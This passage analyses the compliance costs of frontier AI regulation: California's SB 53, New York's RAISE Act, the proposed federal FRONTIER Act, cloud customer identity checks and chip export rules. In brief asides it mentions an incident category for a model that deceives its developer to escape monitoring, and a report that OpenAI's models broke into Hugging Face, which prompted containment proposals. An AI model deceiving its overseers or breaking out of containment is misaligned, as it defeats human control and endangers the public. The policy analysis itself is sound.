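The report itself is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Few events will qualify, because three of the four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The expense comes from being ready to report, since a company with a 72-hour deadline needs engineers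 and lawyers who can judge an incident over a weekend.

In a joint letter reproduced in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade group TechNet objected even to a 15-day reporting deadline because a developer may not have all the facts by then. Both laws let developers amend their reports later, which addresses much of this concern. The groups also wanted 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty and called a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive. The law bases the fine on how serious the violation is, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it.

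Only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking the publishing and reporting rules. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A start-up in the lower tier has legal duties but does not face these fines. The start-up in the EU example, with €5 million in turnover, would not be fined under these clauses, though it could be fined €15 million in Europe. It could still be sued in California if it punished a whistleblower, and the court could order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

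### What revenue measures

The lower tier covers companies that can spend $70 million or more on computing for one model but had revenue of $500 million or less in the previous calendar year. Most are start-ups with rich investors. A company that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing stays in this tier, even though it could easily afford a compliance department.

The three business groups objected to the revenue tier for a different reason, arguing that the law should depend on a model's risk because a small company can build a dangerous model. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on the developer instead of the model. This is a fair criticism of the tier's safety value, but the tier limits costs well because it puts the expensive duties on companies for which they are a tiny share of revenue.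 The legislature openly accepted this trade-off, writing in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day require another law.

Revenue is also easy to check, and companies already calculate it. The revenue of affiliates (organisations that control the developer or that it controls) counts towards the limit, so a large company cannot avoid the higher tier by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

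Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning is less clear. Both laws add the computing power used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so a laboratory that spends 10^22 operations adapting a published model of 10^26 has worked on a frontier model. But a frontier developer is defined by the computing power it "has used, or intends to use", and the laboratory itself used almost none of the total. The better reading is that it has no duties. The business groups asked California to settle the related question of whether the original developer is responsible for models that others have substantially changed, but the enacted text has no clause that does so.

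### Universities: an exemption in one state only

In the amended text published by the New York State Senate, New York's exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" they are doing academic research on AI models. A New York university that trained a frontier model for research would have no duties. If it sold access to the model, it could lose the exemption for that activity. A university in another state gets no exemption for the same research, even if people use its model in New York.

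SB 53 has no academic exemption. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model. The AI chapter does not define "person", so whether the term includes the University of California depends on the state's general law. New York's RAISE Act defines "person" with the same list as SB 1047, ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". A state university in any state is therefore probably not a person under the RAISE Act.

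| University training a model above 10^26 operations | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private, in New York | No exemption | Exempt for academic research |
| Private, elsewhere | No exemption | No exemption |
| Public, in New York | Unclear | Exempt for academic research, and probably not a "person" |
| Public, elsewhere | Unclear | Probably not a "person" |

The least protected institutions are private universities outside New York, such as Stanford and Harvard. The revenue tier would not help them, because Harvard takes in several billion dollars a year and many research universities exceed $500 million. Neither law defines "gross revenues", so a university could argue that grants, gifts or investment returns should not count. A university with a hospital would struggle to get under the limit this way, because patient fees are plainly revenue and the university must include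 the income of any hospital it controls.

A private university that passed 10^26 operations would therefore go straight into the higher tier, with the same framework, quarterly summaries and possible fines as Google. A start-up with the same model and a bigger computing budget could stay in the lower tier. Only the compute threshold, which no university is close to reaching, prevents this odd result. If a legislature lowered the threshold to 10^24 or 10^23 without adding an academic exemption, the revenue tier would put research universities under the same rules as large technology companies.

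A university exemption also does not cover companies that work with the university. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and academic institutions, warned in *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* that corporate laboratories might end their collaborations with New York universities to avoid liability under the version that the legislature passed in 2025. That version held developers to an "unreasonable risk" standard. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller ones trained to imitate it, if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 rental price, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than Apertus used.

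The final text has neither provision, so the threat to joint research is now much weaker. A company that trains a frontier model with a New York university must still file its own reports, but it would have to file them even if it trained the model alone.

### Empire AI and CalCompute

New York also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a group of universities and research institutions that share a state-backed computing centre, and does not limit this exemption to academic research. The consortium is the organisation most likely to give New York academics enough compute for a frontier model, and it would remain exempt from the Act even if it expanded.

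California plans its own public computing cluster, CalCompute. SB 53 creates a 14-member group to design it, including four members from the University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories. The group must report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who could use it and how to fund it. It must also try to place the cluster within the University of California. The committee's analysis describes the project as a response to academics' lack of computing power. The prospect of hosting the cluster gave the university a reason to support SB 53, and it registered its support.

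SB 53's CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it separately. The cluster would need about 32,000 H100s to train a model of 10^26 operations in three months, and they would cost nearly $1 billion at the price used earlier. If California built such a cluster, its users would have no exemption like Empire AI's, though the state could add one now at no cost.

### New York's charge for its own regulator

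New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the supervising office's cost of running the programme before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people, and the company must renew it every two years or when the information changes. The Act does not require the office to approve the statement, so the requirement is not a licence.

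A private company must disclose everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must disclose only owners of 50% or more.

The Act divides the office's direct and indirect costs among large developers in "pro rata shares" but does not specify the basis for the shares. The basis matters a great deal to a company just over the revenue limit. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and ten developers register, nine with revenue of $100 billion each and one just over the limit with $500 million. With equal shares, each pays $500,000, which is 0.1% of the smallest company's revenue and 0.0005% of the others'. With shares based on revenue, the smallest pays about $2,800.

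The total depends on how large the office becomes. The office, called DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Its registration portal opened on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of whatever it owes.

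Universities and lower-tier developers do not pay the charge. In California, taxpayers pay for handling the reports. New York will at least have a measured cost, because the department will have to send invoices.

### Estimates of the working time

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that a company developing frontier models would need between 1,070 and 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year. The figures come from chatbots that were asked to read the bill and estimate the hours, the same method Rinehart used on the Commerce rule. The estimates predate the 2026 amendments, so they apply to a version of the law that New York never enforced.

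The method has given inconsistent results elsewhere. For a California privacy rule that requires risk assessments, economists who had consulted the industry estimated 120 hours of work in the first year. ChatGPT's answers to Rinehart ranged from 90 to 250 hours, and Claude's and Grok's from 400 to 580.

The estimate is still useful as a rough check on scale. At $100 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $281,000, which is about 0.06% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million limit and 0.2% of the computing bill for a run of 10^26 operations. The hours would have to be many times higher to affect such a company's decisions. In the unlikely case that a university research group fell into the higher tier, the same $281,000 would pay nearly three junior staff for a year.

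In a 2025 letter to the California legislature, Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed, and mentioned its published safety policy and system cards. That suggests the bill would add little cost for the leading companies, though Anthropic also stood to gain from a law that stopped rivals from saving money by doing less. The three business groups wrote that the bill would impose significant costs on responsible developers. Neither letter, as the committee prints it, includes an estimate of the dollars or hours that compliance would require.

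Official reports are unlikely to include an estimate of compliance costs. Both states must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but neither has to collect data on what compliance costs. The companies' own accounts may come closest to providing a measurement, if companies ever separate the cost of these laws from that of safety work they would have done anyway.

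### How the costs could grow

New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without a new law. California left such changes to the legislature, which will receive yearly recommendations from the state's technology department. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Either state could accept incident reports filed under an equivalent federal rule, so developers would not have to prepare separate ones, though they would still have to send New York a copy.

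New York may soon go further. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use. Hochul has also said the state could require an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. Audits and a shutdown capability, which were both in SB 1047, would cost far more than the present reports, and a limit on computing resources could delay training.

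## The FRONTIER Act of 2026: tiers set by spending, and paid outside audits

The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits nationwide, which New York is only considering. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's tiers depend on a developer's AI spending as well as its revenue. This would keep almost all universities out of the expensive tiers, although the bill has no academic exemption.

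### The three tiers

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The amounts of money are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
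| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

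A developer's tier could change on the first day of any month. A company newly classed as large would have 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register, though nobody would have to do so in the first year after the bill became law.

AI spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the company records it as an investment. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers. A company that trains and runs models on the same chips would therefore have to split the cost of the chips between the two uses, and if its spending were near a threshold, it would need an accountant to justify the split.

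The totals include affiliates, but the bill defines an affiliate as an organisation that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes directly owned subsidiaries. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, but it could let a large company keep its AI subsidiary in a lower tier.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report similar to the one California requires, at a similarly low cost. Incident reporting would take more work than in California, because the bill counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident, even if it causes no harm. The fines are also harsher than in California or New York, because they can build up daily and apply at every tier.

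### No exemption for research

The 74-page bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no exemption for universities, non-profits or research. It defines a frontier developer as any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model. New York's law covers only nongovernmental organisations, but the bill has no such limit, so it would plausibly cover state universities too.

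Two of the bill's definitions help researchers. The bill applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and be adaptable to many kinds of task. The developer of a model that only predicted the weather would have no duties under the bill, however large the model was. The duty to publish a report begins when a developer deploys a model, and sharing a model with others mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A university could therefore let other laboratories test its frontier model without publishing the report, but it would have to publish one before putting the model online for everyone.

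The university would still have to report incidents. If a student copied the model's unreleased weights from a shared cluster without permission, the university would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and few academic computing centres have staff on call to do that.

### Sorting a university, a start-up and a leading laboratory

Suppose that three organisations have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The figures below are invented, and cover three years.

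- A rich university had $18 billion in revenue and spent $300 million on AI, including $125 million on computing for the model.
- A start-up with wealthy investors had $20 million in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI.
- A leading laboratory had $40 billion in revenue and spent $60 billion on AI.

The table applies the bill's dollar amounts in four ways.

| Test | University | Start-up | Laboratory |
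| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both revenue and spending (the bill) | Frontier | Frontier | Very large |
| Revenue alone | Very large | Frontier | Very large |
| Spending alone | Frontier | Very large | Very large |
| Either revenue or spending | Very large | Very large | Very large |

Under the bill, the university only has to publish model reports and report incidents. If revenue alone set the tiers, the university would be in the same tier as the laboratory, much as it is under the $500 million limit in California and New York, because revenue includes tuition, grants and hospital fees, which don't measure how much AI an institution develops. The university would have to more than triple its AI spending to leave the lowest tier. Harvard's proposed $25 million purchase of GPUs is 2.5% of the $1 billion threshold.

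The start-up also stays in the lowest tier, which is harder to defend. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. A company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. King wants the top tier to include any frontier developer that passes either the revenue or the spending threshold.

That would cover the start-up, but also the university, which would have to hire a licensed verification organisation because of a single research model. A test based on spending alone would close the loophole without covering the university. It shouldn't burden start-ups much, because a company that can spend $12 billion on AI can afford an audit.

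The loophole is smaller between the lower two tiers. The threshold of $50 million in revenue over three years averages less than $17 million a year, so a start-up spending billions would probably count as large soon after it began selling a successful product. It could then stay in the middle tier for years, with an annual audit but no licensed verifier, until its revenue passed $5 billion.

### Who pays for the audits, and how much

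The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, but it cannot make the fee depend on the findings. Verification is harder than auditing because the verification organisation must judge whether the safety framework is good enough, as well as whether the developer follows it. A very large developer must pay for both auditing and verification.

A large developer may also have to pay for outside testing. Its framework must explain how it uses a third party to assess its models' risks, and neither the compliance audit nor the verification replaces that assessment.

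The bill sets no prices. The closest estimate is The Future Society's €410,000 for the outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^26 operations. An audit of a whole company would take longer. For illustration, at $395 an hour, the contract rate for engineers that Rinehart cites, ten specialists working for three months would cost about $2 million, and thirty working all year on verification would cost about $24 million.

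| Developer at the bottom of its tier | Illustrative annual fees | Share of annual AI spending | Share of annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $2 million | 0.6% | 12% |
| Very large | $26 million | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The burden is small relative to spending in both tiers. A large developer with very little revenue would use investors' money to pay for audits, as it would for nearly all its other expenses.

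These fees don't cover the company's own work, such as the time its engineers would spend explaining their systems to the auditors. A company can make auditors read documents on its premises and limit their note-taking, which protects its secrets but makes the audit slower and probably more expensive.

The top tier's costs are also hard to predict. The verification organisation can report more often than every six months, and the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order extra assessments at any time. After each regular report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will act on the recommendations. Following them could cost more than the fees, for example if they included buying new security equipment.

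King expects competition to keep fees down, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Fathom, which welcomed the bill, likewise describes it as a way to build a competitive marketplace. But the same competition could reward lenient verifiers. To discourage this, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix. That would give verifiers a reason to do more work than their clients want to pay for.

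Audit prices could stay high because each verification organisation would have to recover the cost of its staff and methods from very few customers. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", and only some of them would be in the top tier. But the bill shields verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which should make their insurance cheaper. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of verifiers and whether they could meet demand, but it would not have to report what they charged.

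The registration fee would probably be much smaller than the cost of an audit, because it would cover only the cost of running the register. New York charges large developers for its whole programme. Federal taxpayers would pay for licensing the verifiers and reading the reports. A large developer that did not register could be fined $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York.

Some of this spending may happen even if Congress never passes the bill. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also involves outside auditors. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. For these six companies, the bill would add only the cost of what it requires beyond the audits they have already promised. Minimum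 standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before the standards exist and have to repeat part of their work. If published, the audit contracts could provide the first real prices.

### What it costs to stop work

A forced pause could cost far more than an audit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $4.3 million a day at the 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour per chip, so leaving it idle for 45 days would cost about $194 million. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for work that the order did not restrict.

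An order could apply to a frontier developer in any tier, including a university. It would also bind anyone who knew about it and was working with the developer on the suspended model, so a university research group in a joint project would have to stop too. A deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

The power is meant for emergencies, so most developers would never bear this cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a routine delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Leaving the same cluster idle for that long would cost $259 million to $389 million, but the company could keep using it to serve customers and continue its research with older models. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the laboratories,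 which would cost money, as the bill's audits would.

### Replacing state rules

The sponsors argue that a single national standard would spare companies from following differing state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure of catastrophic risks. Rep. Trahan's office lists the California and New York laws and an Illinois law, SB 315, among the bill's targets.

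King describes the bill as overriding "new" state laws, which makes the saving uncertain. If a court read "new" to mean only laws passed after the federal one, existing state laws would survive, and companies would have to comply with both state and federal law.

Even if the Act displaced all three state laws, the immediate saving would be modest. If each law cost $281,000, the highest estimate for New York's, the saving would be $843,000, less than half the illustrative price of one audit. The actual saving would be smaller because the states' requirements overlap.

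Pre-emption would save more by preventing future laws. Without it, a large developer might have to pay for two audits a year if New York passed its proposed audit law, and for more if other states followed.

States would keep some role. California's whistleblower rules are outside the three areas and would probably stay in force. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the rules, so companies could face more than one enforcer.

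The change for universities would depend on where they are. If a private university such as Stanford or Harvard trained a frontier model, it would move from the states' higher tier to the lowest federal one. New York universities and the Empire AI consortium would lose the benefit of the state's academic exemption, which does not apply to federal duties.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The department would have to review them at least every two years and publish its reasons for changing or keeping them. It would consider inflation, the cost of training and improvements in efficiency. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

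Only Congress could lower the 10^26 threshold, which protects universities and small companies. But without regular increases in the threshold, more developers would cross it as computing gets cheaper.

King objects that developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute, and wants the department to be able to raise or lower the threshold. King would also cover models that score highly on official benchmarks, however much compute they used. A university could then no longer tell in advance from compute alone whether a model would be covered, and might find out only after testing the finished model.

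### From the wider draft to the bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this, according to King. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

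Stringer (2026), in *The Great American AI Act*, explained the draft to members of UIDP, an organisation for universities and companies that do research together. Stringer, a policy adviser at the consultancy Van Scoyoc Associates, expected it to affect universities mainly through purchasing, checks on suppliers and research agreements with companies. For instance, a laboratory that has to satisfy an auditor may ask a university partner to document how the university protects a model. The single standard for developing models might make the law clearer for universities, but Stringer warned that the standard was not a blanket exemption. UIDP notes that the article does not represent its members' views.

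The draft applied its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have included many research universities if they had trained a large enough model. The July bill's spending test removed that problem. But the bill also left out the draft's permanent legal basis for the National AI Research Resource, which universities had reason to want because the resource gives researchers access to computing power.

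The narrower bill won over some of the draft's critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill after the sponsors limited its pre-emption, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports.

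OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI's support suggests that it thinks it can afford the audits, but a large company can afford them more easily than a new competitor can.

Franklin argues that the bill lets smaller innovators work on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". That is right for nearly all start-ups, because a company that has never trained a model with 10^26 operations has no duties under the bill. Stringer reports, however, that some Republicans thought the wider draft went too far, while some Democrats thought it did not go far enough.

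After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such rules could cost more than the bill's reports, because a developer would have to build and maintain secure test environments. If they applied to every frontier developer, they would be the first expensive duty in the lowest tier.

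### Where the bill stands

Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Subramanyam pushed for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

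On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The tiers and duties described here are those of the July bill, and the update may change them. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

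## Checks on chip buyers and cloud customers

The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers of very large models, so it would not affect a doctoral student who rents eight GPUs for a week. Rules for companies that sell or rent out chips can still affect that student, because those companies may have to check customers of any size. The student may then face extra paperwork, a delay or a higher price.

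### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024, eight months before it proposed the reporting rule for developers, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) draws on two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report AI training.

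Each provider would have to write and run a customer identification programme, with these steps:

1. Collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses.
2. Work out which customers are foreign or have a foreign owner with substantial control or a stake of at least 25%.
3. Verify the identity of those customers and owners, and decide when to refuse or close an account if this fails.
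4. Keep the records for two years after the customer last uses or closes the account.
5. Make foreign resellers run similar programmes, and drop any that don't within 30 days.
6. Update the programme and certify it to the department every year.

A provider would also have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and state that the training run took place. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later.

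The identity checks had no compute threshold and covered any service that let customers run their own software on rented machines, including free trials. A foreign student who wanted one GPU for an afternoon would have gone through the same basic procedure as a foreign company renting thousands, although providers could adjust their methods to the risk. American customers would have given their details, but providers would not have had to verify them.

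A provider could avoid the identity checks by showing that it had a good programme to prevent abuse of its services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study of how providers might set up such programmes, possibly as a consortium. A shared programme would suit small companies because they could split the fixed costs.

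### The official estimate

BIS estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year and affect between 25 and 1,837 providers. The lower figures cover a core group of cloud companies. The upper figures add all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most did not sell cloud services. About 99% of these resellers had 500 employees or fewer. BIS considered exempting small companies but decided that hackers would then use those companies' services.

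BIS allowed 20 minutes for each identity check, or about $39 of a manager's time. Its upper cost estimate was $71.5 million a year, enough for about 1.8 million checks, or 1,000 per provider. Its lower estimate was $77,880, enough for only 2,000 checks across the whole industry. That is far too few, because the 25 providers in the core group include the four large companies that dominate the market.

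Much of the upper estimate does not depend on the number of customers. Updating the written programmes accounts for $72.8 million and the annual certificates for $15.2 million, which together average about $48,000 per provider.

BIS also estimated that providers would need 245,229 hours to study the rule and to write and start running their programmes, about 49 times the 5,000 hours in its later estimate for developers. Each check was simple, but the cloud rule would have covered far more companies and customers.

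BIS made an arithmetic error when it estimated the government's cost of reviewing notifications. It put the cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, two staff members for each, ten hours per person and $102.30 an hour, but those numbers multiply to $1,023,000.

### The industry's objections

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers* that the department received nearly 500 comments. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized businesses, argued that a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone. It also thought the definition of a cloud service could cover blogging platforms and online storage. A small company that couldn't afford to check everyone would have to accept the legal risk.

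The coalition compared the official $39 with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks look for signs of money laundering in these reviews, which can take months and are much more work than confirming a name and a payment method. The survey also came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. A cloud check probably costs far less than the survey's figures, but 20 minutes looks short for a foreign company with several owners.

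The table shows each price as a share of what a customer might spend, using the 2024 rental price and the chip speed from the earlier calculations.

| What the customer rents | Rental cost | $39 check | $500 check | $4,500 check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One H100 for ten hours | $18 | 217% | 2,778% | 25,000% |
| Eight H100s for a week | $2,419 | 1.6% | 21% | 186% |
| A run of 10^23 operations | $125,000 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
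| A run the size of GPT-4's | $26 million | Under 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

A provider checks a customer once per account, so checking regular customers costs less than these percentages imply. But checking someone who opens an account for a single small experiment could easily cost more than they spend. A provider that had to spend $500 checking each foreign customer might stop accepting small ones.

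Eleven trade associations, in a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), objected to the training reports on different grounds, arguing that cloud companies usually do not know how their customers train or protect models and so could not report it. They also doubted that criminals would give their real names. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had similarly concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the checks costly, especially for small businesses, and wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

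The industry had an interest in making the costs look high, and its best figure came from banking. But its complaint that the rule was too broad is convincing, because a rule meant partly to find a few very large training runs would have required paperwork from millions of people who were not training anything.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the instruction to collect the training reports, but the identity checks are based on President Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still revive them.

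### Checking only the largest customers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed checking only customers above a compute threshold, which would exempt almost all of these customers. They suggested starting at about 2 × 10^25 operations, the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Only a handful of models had used that much, and the cost of a check would be negligible for a customer that could rent $26 million of computing.

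The check would be much more thorough than the one BIS proposed. The customer would provide proof of incorporation, lists of directors and senior managers, identity documents for its owners, and a general description of what it planned to do. The provider would then watch for changes in use. It could see from its billing records that an account was approaching the threshold, so it would not need to look at code or data.

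Egan and Heim expect the burden to be low because few customers would reach the threshold and the providers that serve them are rich. They acknowledge that similar checks in banking have become very expensive. Complying with financial crime rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. But banks must check ordinary account holders, whereas this scheme would affect very few cloud customers.

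Evasion could make it hard to limit the checks to large customers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid this. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or cloud companies. To catch this, providers would have to compare customers who are each below the threshold, and competition law may restrict them from sharing such information. Stricter efforts to prevent evasion would also subject more small customers to the checks.

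Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can usually distinguish large-scale training from other work, and estimate its compute, using information they mostly have already. This includes the number and type of chips, how long they run and how the network connects them. A provider could then concentrate on accounts that look like part of a large training run. Under the paper's proposal, cloud companies would have a bigger role than in Egan and Heim's scheme, because they would also secure their infrastructure, keep records and act against customers who broke the rules.

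| Scheme | Customers whose identity the provider verifies | What a typical academic user would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS proposal | All foreign customers | Give contact and payment details, and prove identity if foreign |
| Egan and Heim | Those above roughly the compute used for GPT-4 | Nothing new |
| *Governing Through the Cloud* | Mainly those doing frontier-scale work | Nothing new, though the provider may classify the workload |

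The two research proposals would cost ordinary users far less. They would also do much less to find the hackers BIS was looking for, because few cyberattacks need thousands of GPUs. A government that wants to find hackers and also monitor large-scale computing could run separate checks, with light ones for general abuse and a full investigation only above the compute threshold.

### Chip exports and the exemption for small orders

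If a university outside the United States buys its own machines, its supplier may need an export licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that would have extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world, with wide exceptions for close allies.

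The rule also exempted small orders. As Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains, each recipient could receive chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without the seller needing a licence. Total processing performance is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 in the 16-bit format, this gives

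989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

The Biden White House gave the same figure of roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs and named universities, medical institutions and research organisations among those that would benefit.

This was a generous limit for academic work. At $30,000 each, 1,700 H100s cost about $51 million, twice what Harvard was considering spending. They could complete a training run of 10^23 operations in under two days and one of 10^25 in under six months. A university could also have bought another 1,700 the following January. Only a national facility was likely to exceed the limit, and the largest one described earlier, Isambard-AI, is in Britain, one of the close allies.

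The limit would have tightened over time because it measured performance instead of counting chips. If new chips were twice as fast as an H100, the exemption would have covered only 850 of them. A university could still have gotten the same amount of computing, but it would have had less room to keep up as research needed more.

### What replaced the diffusion rule

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the government never enforced it. Some older requirements remained. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters still needed a licence to supply any organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the organisation was located. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*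 (2026), the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule suspended only the controls based on the chips' destination.

Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department then considered requiring permission for exports to every country but withdrew the draft rule in March 2026. The draft reportedly had an easier route for small orders. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* puts the limit for that route at 1,000 GB300s, a newer and much faster Nvidia chip.

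A replacement came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the diffusion rule and makes two changes that matter to buyers and cloud customers:

- Exporters need a licence to supply an overseas data centre that rents significant amounts of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers.
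- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Commerce Department skipped the usual consultation and invited comments after publication.

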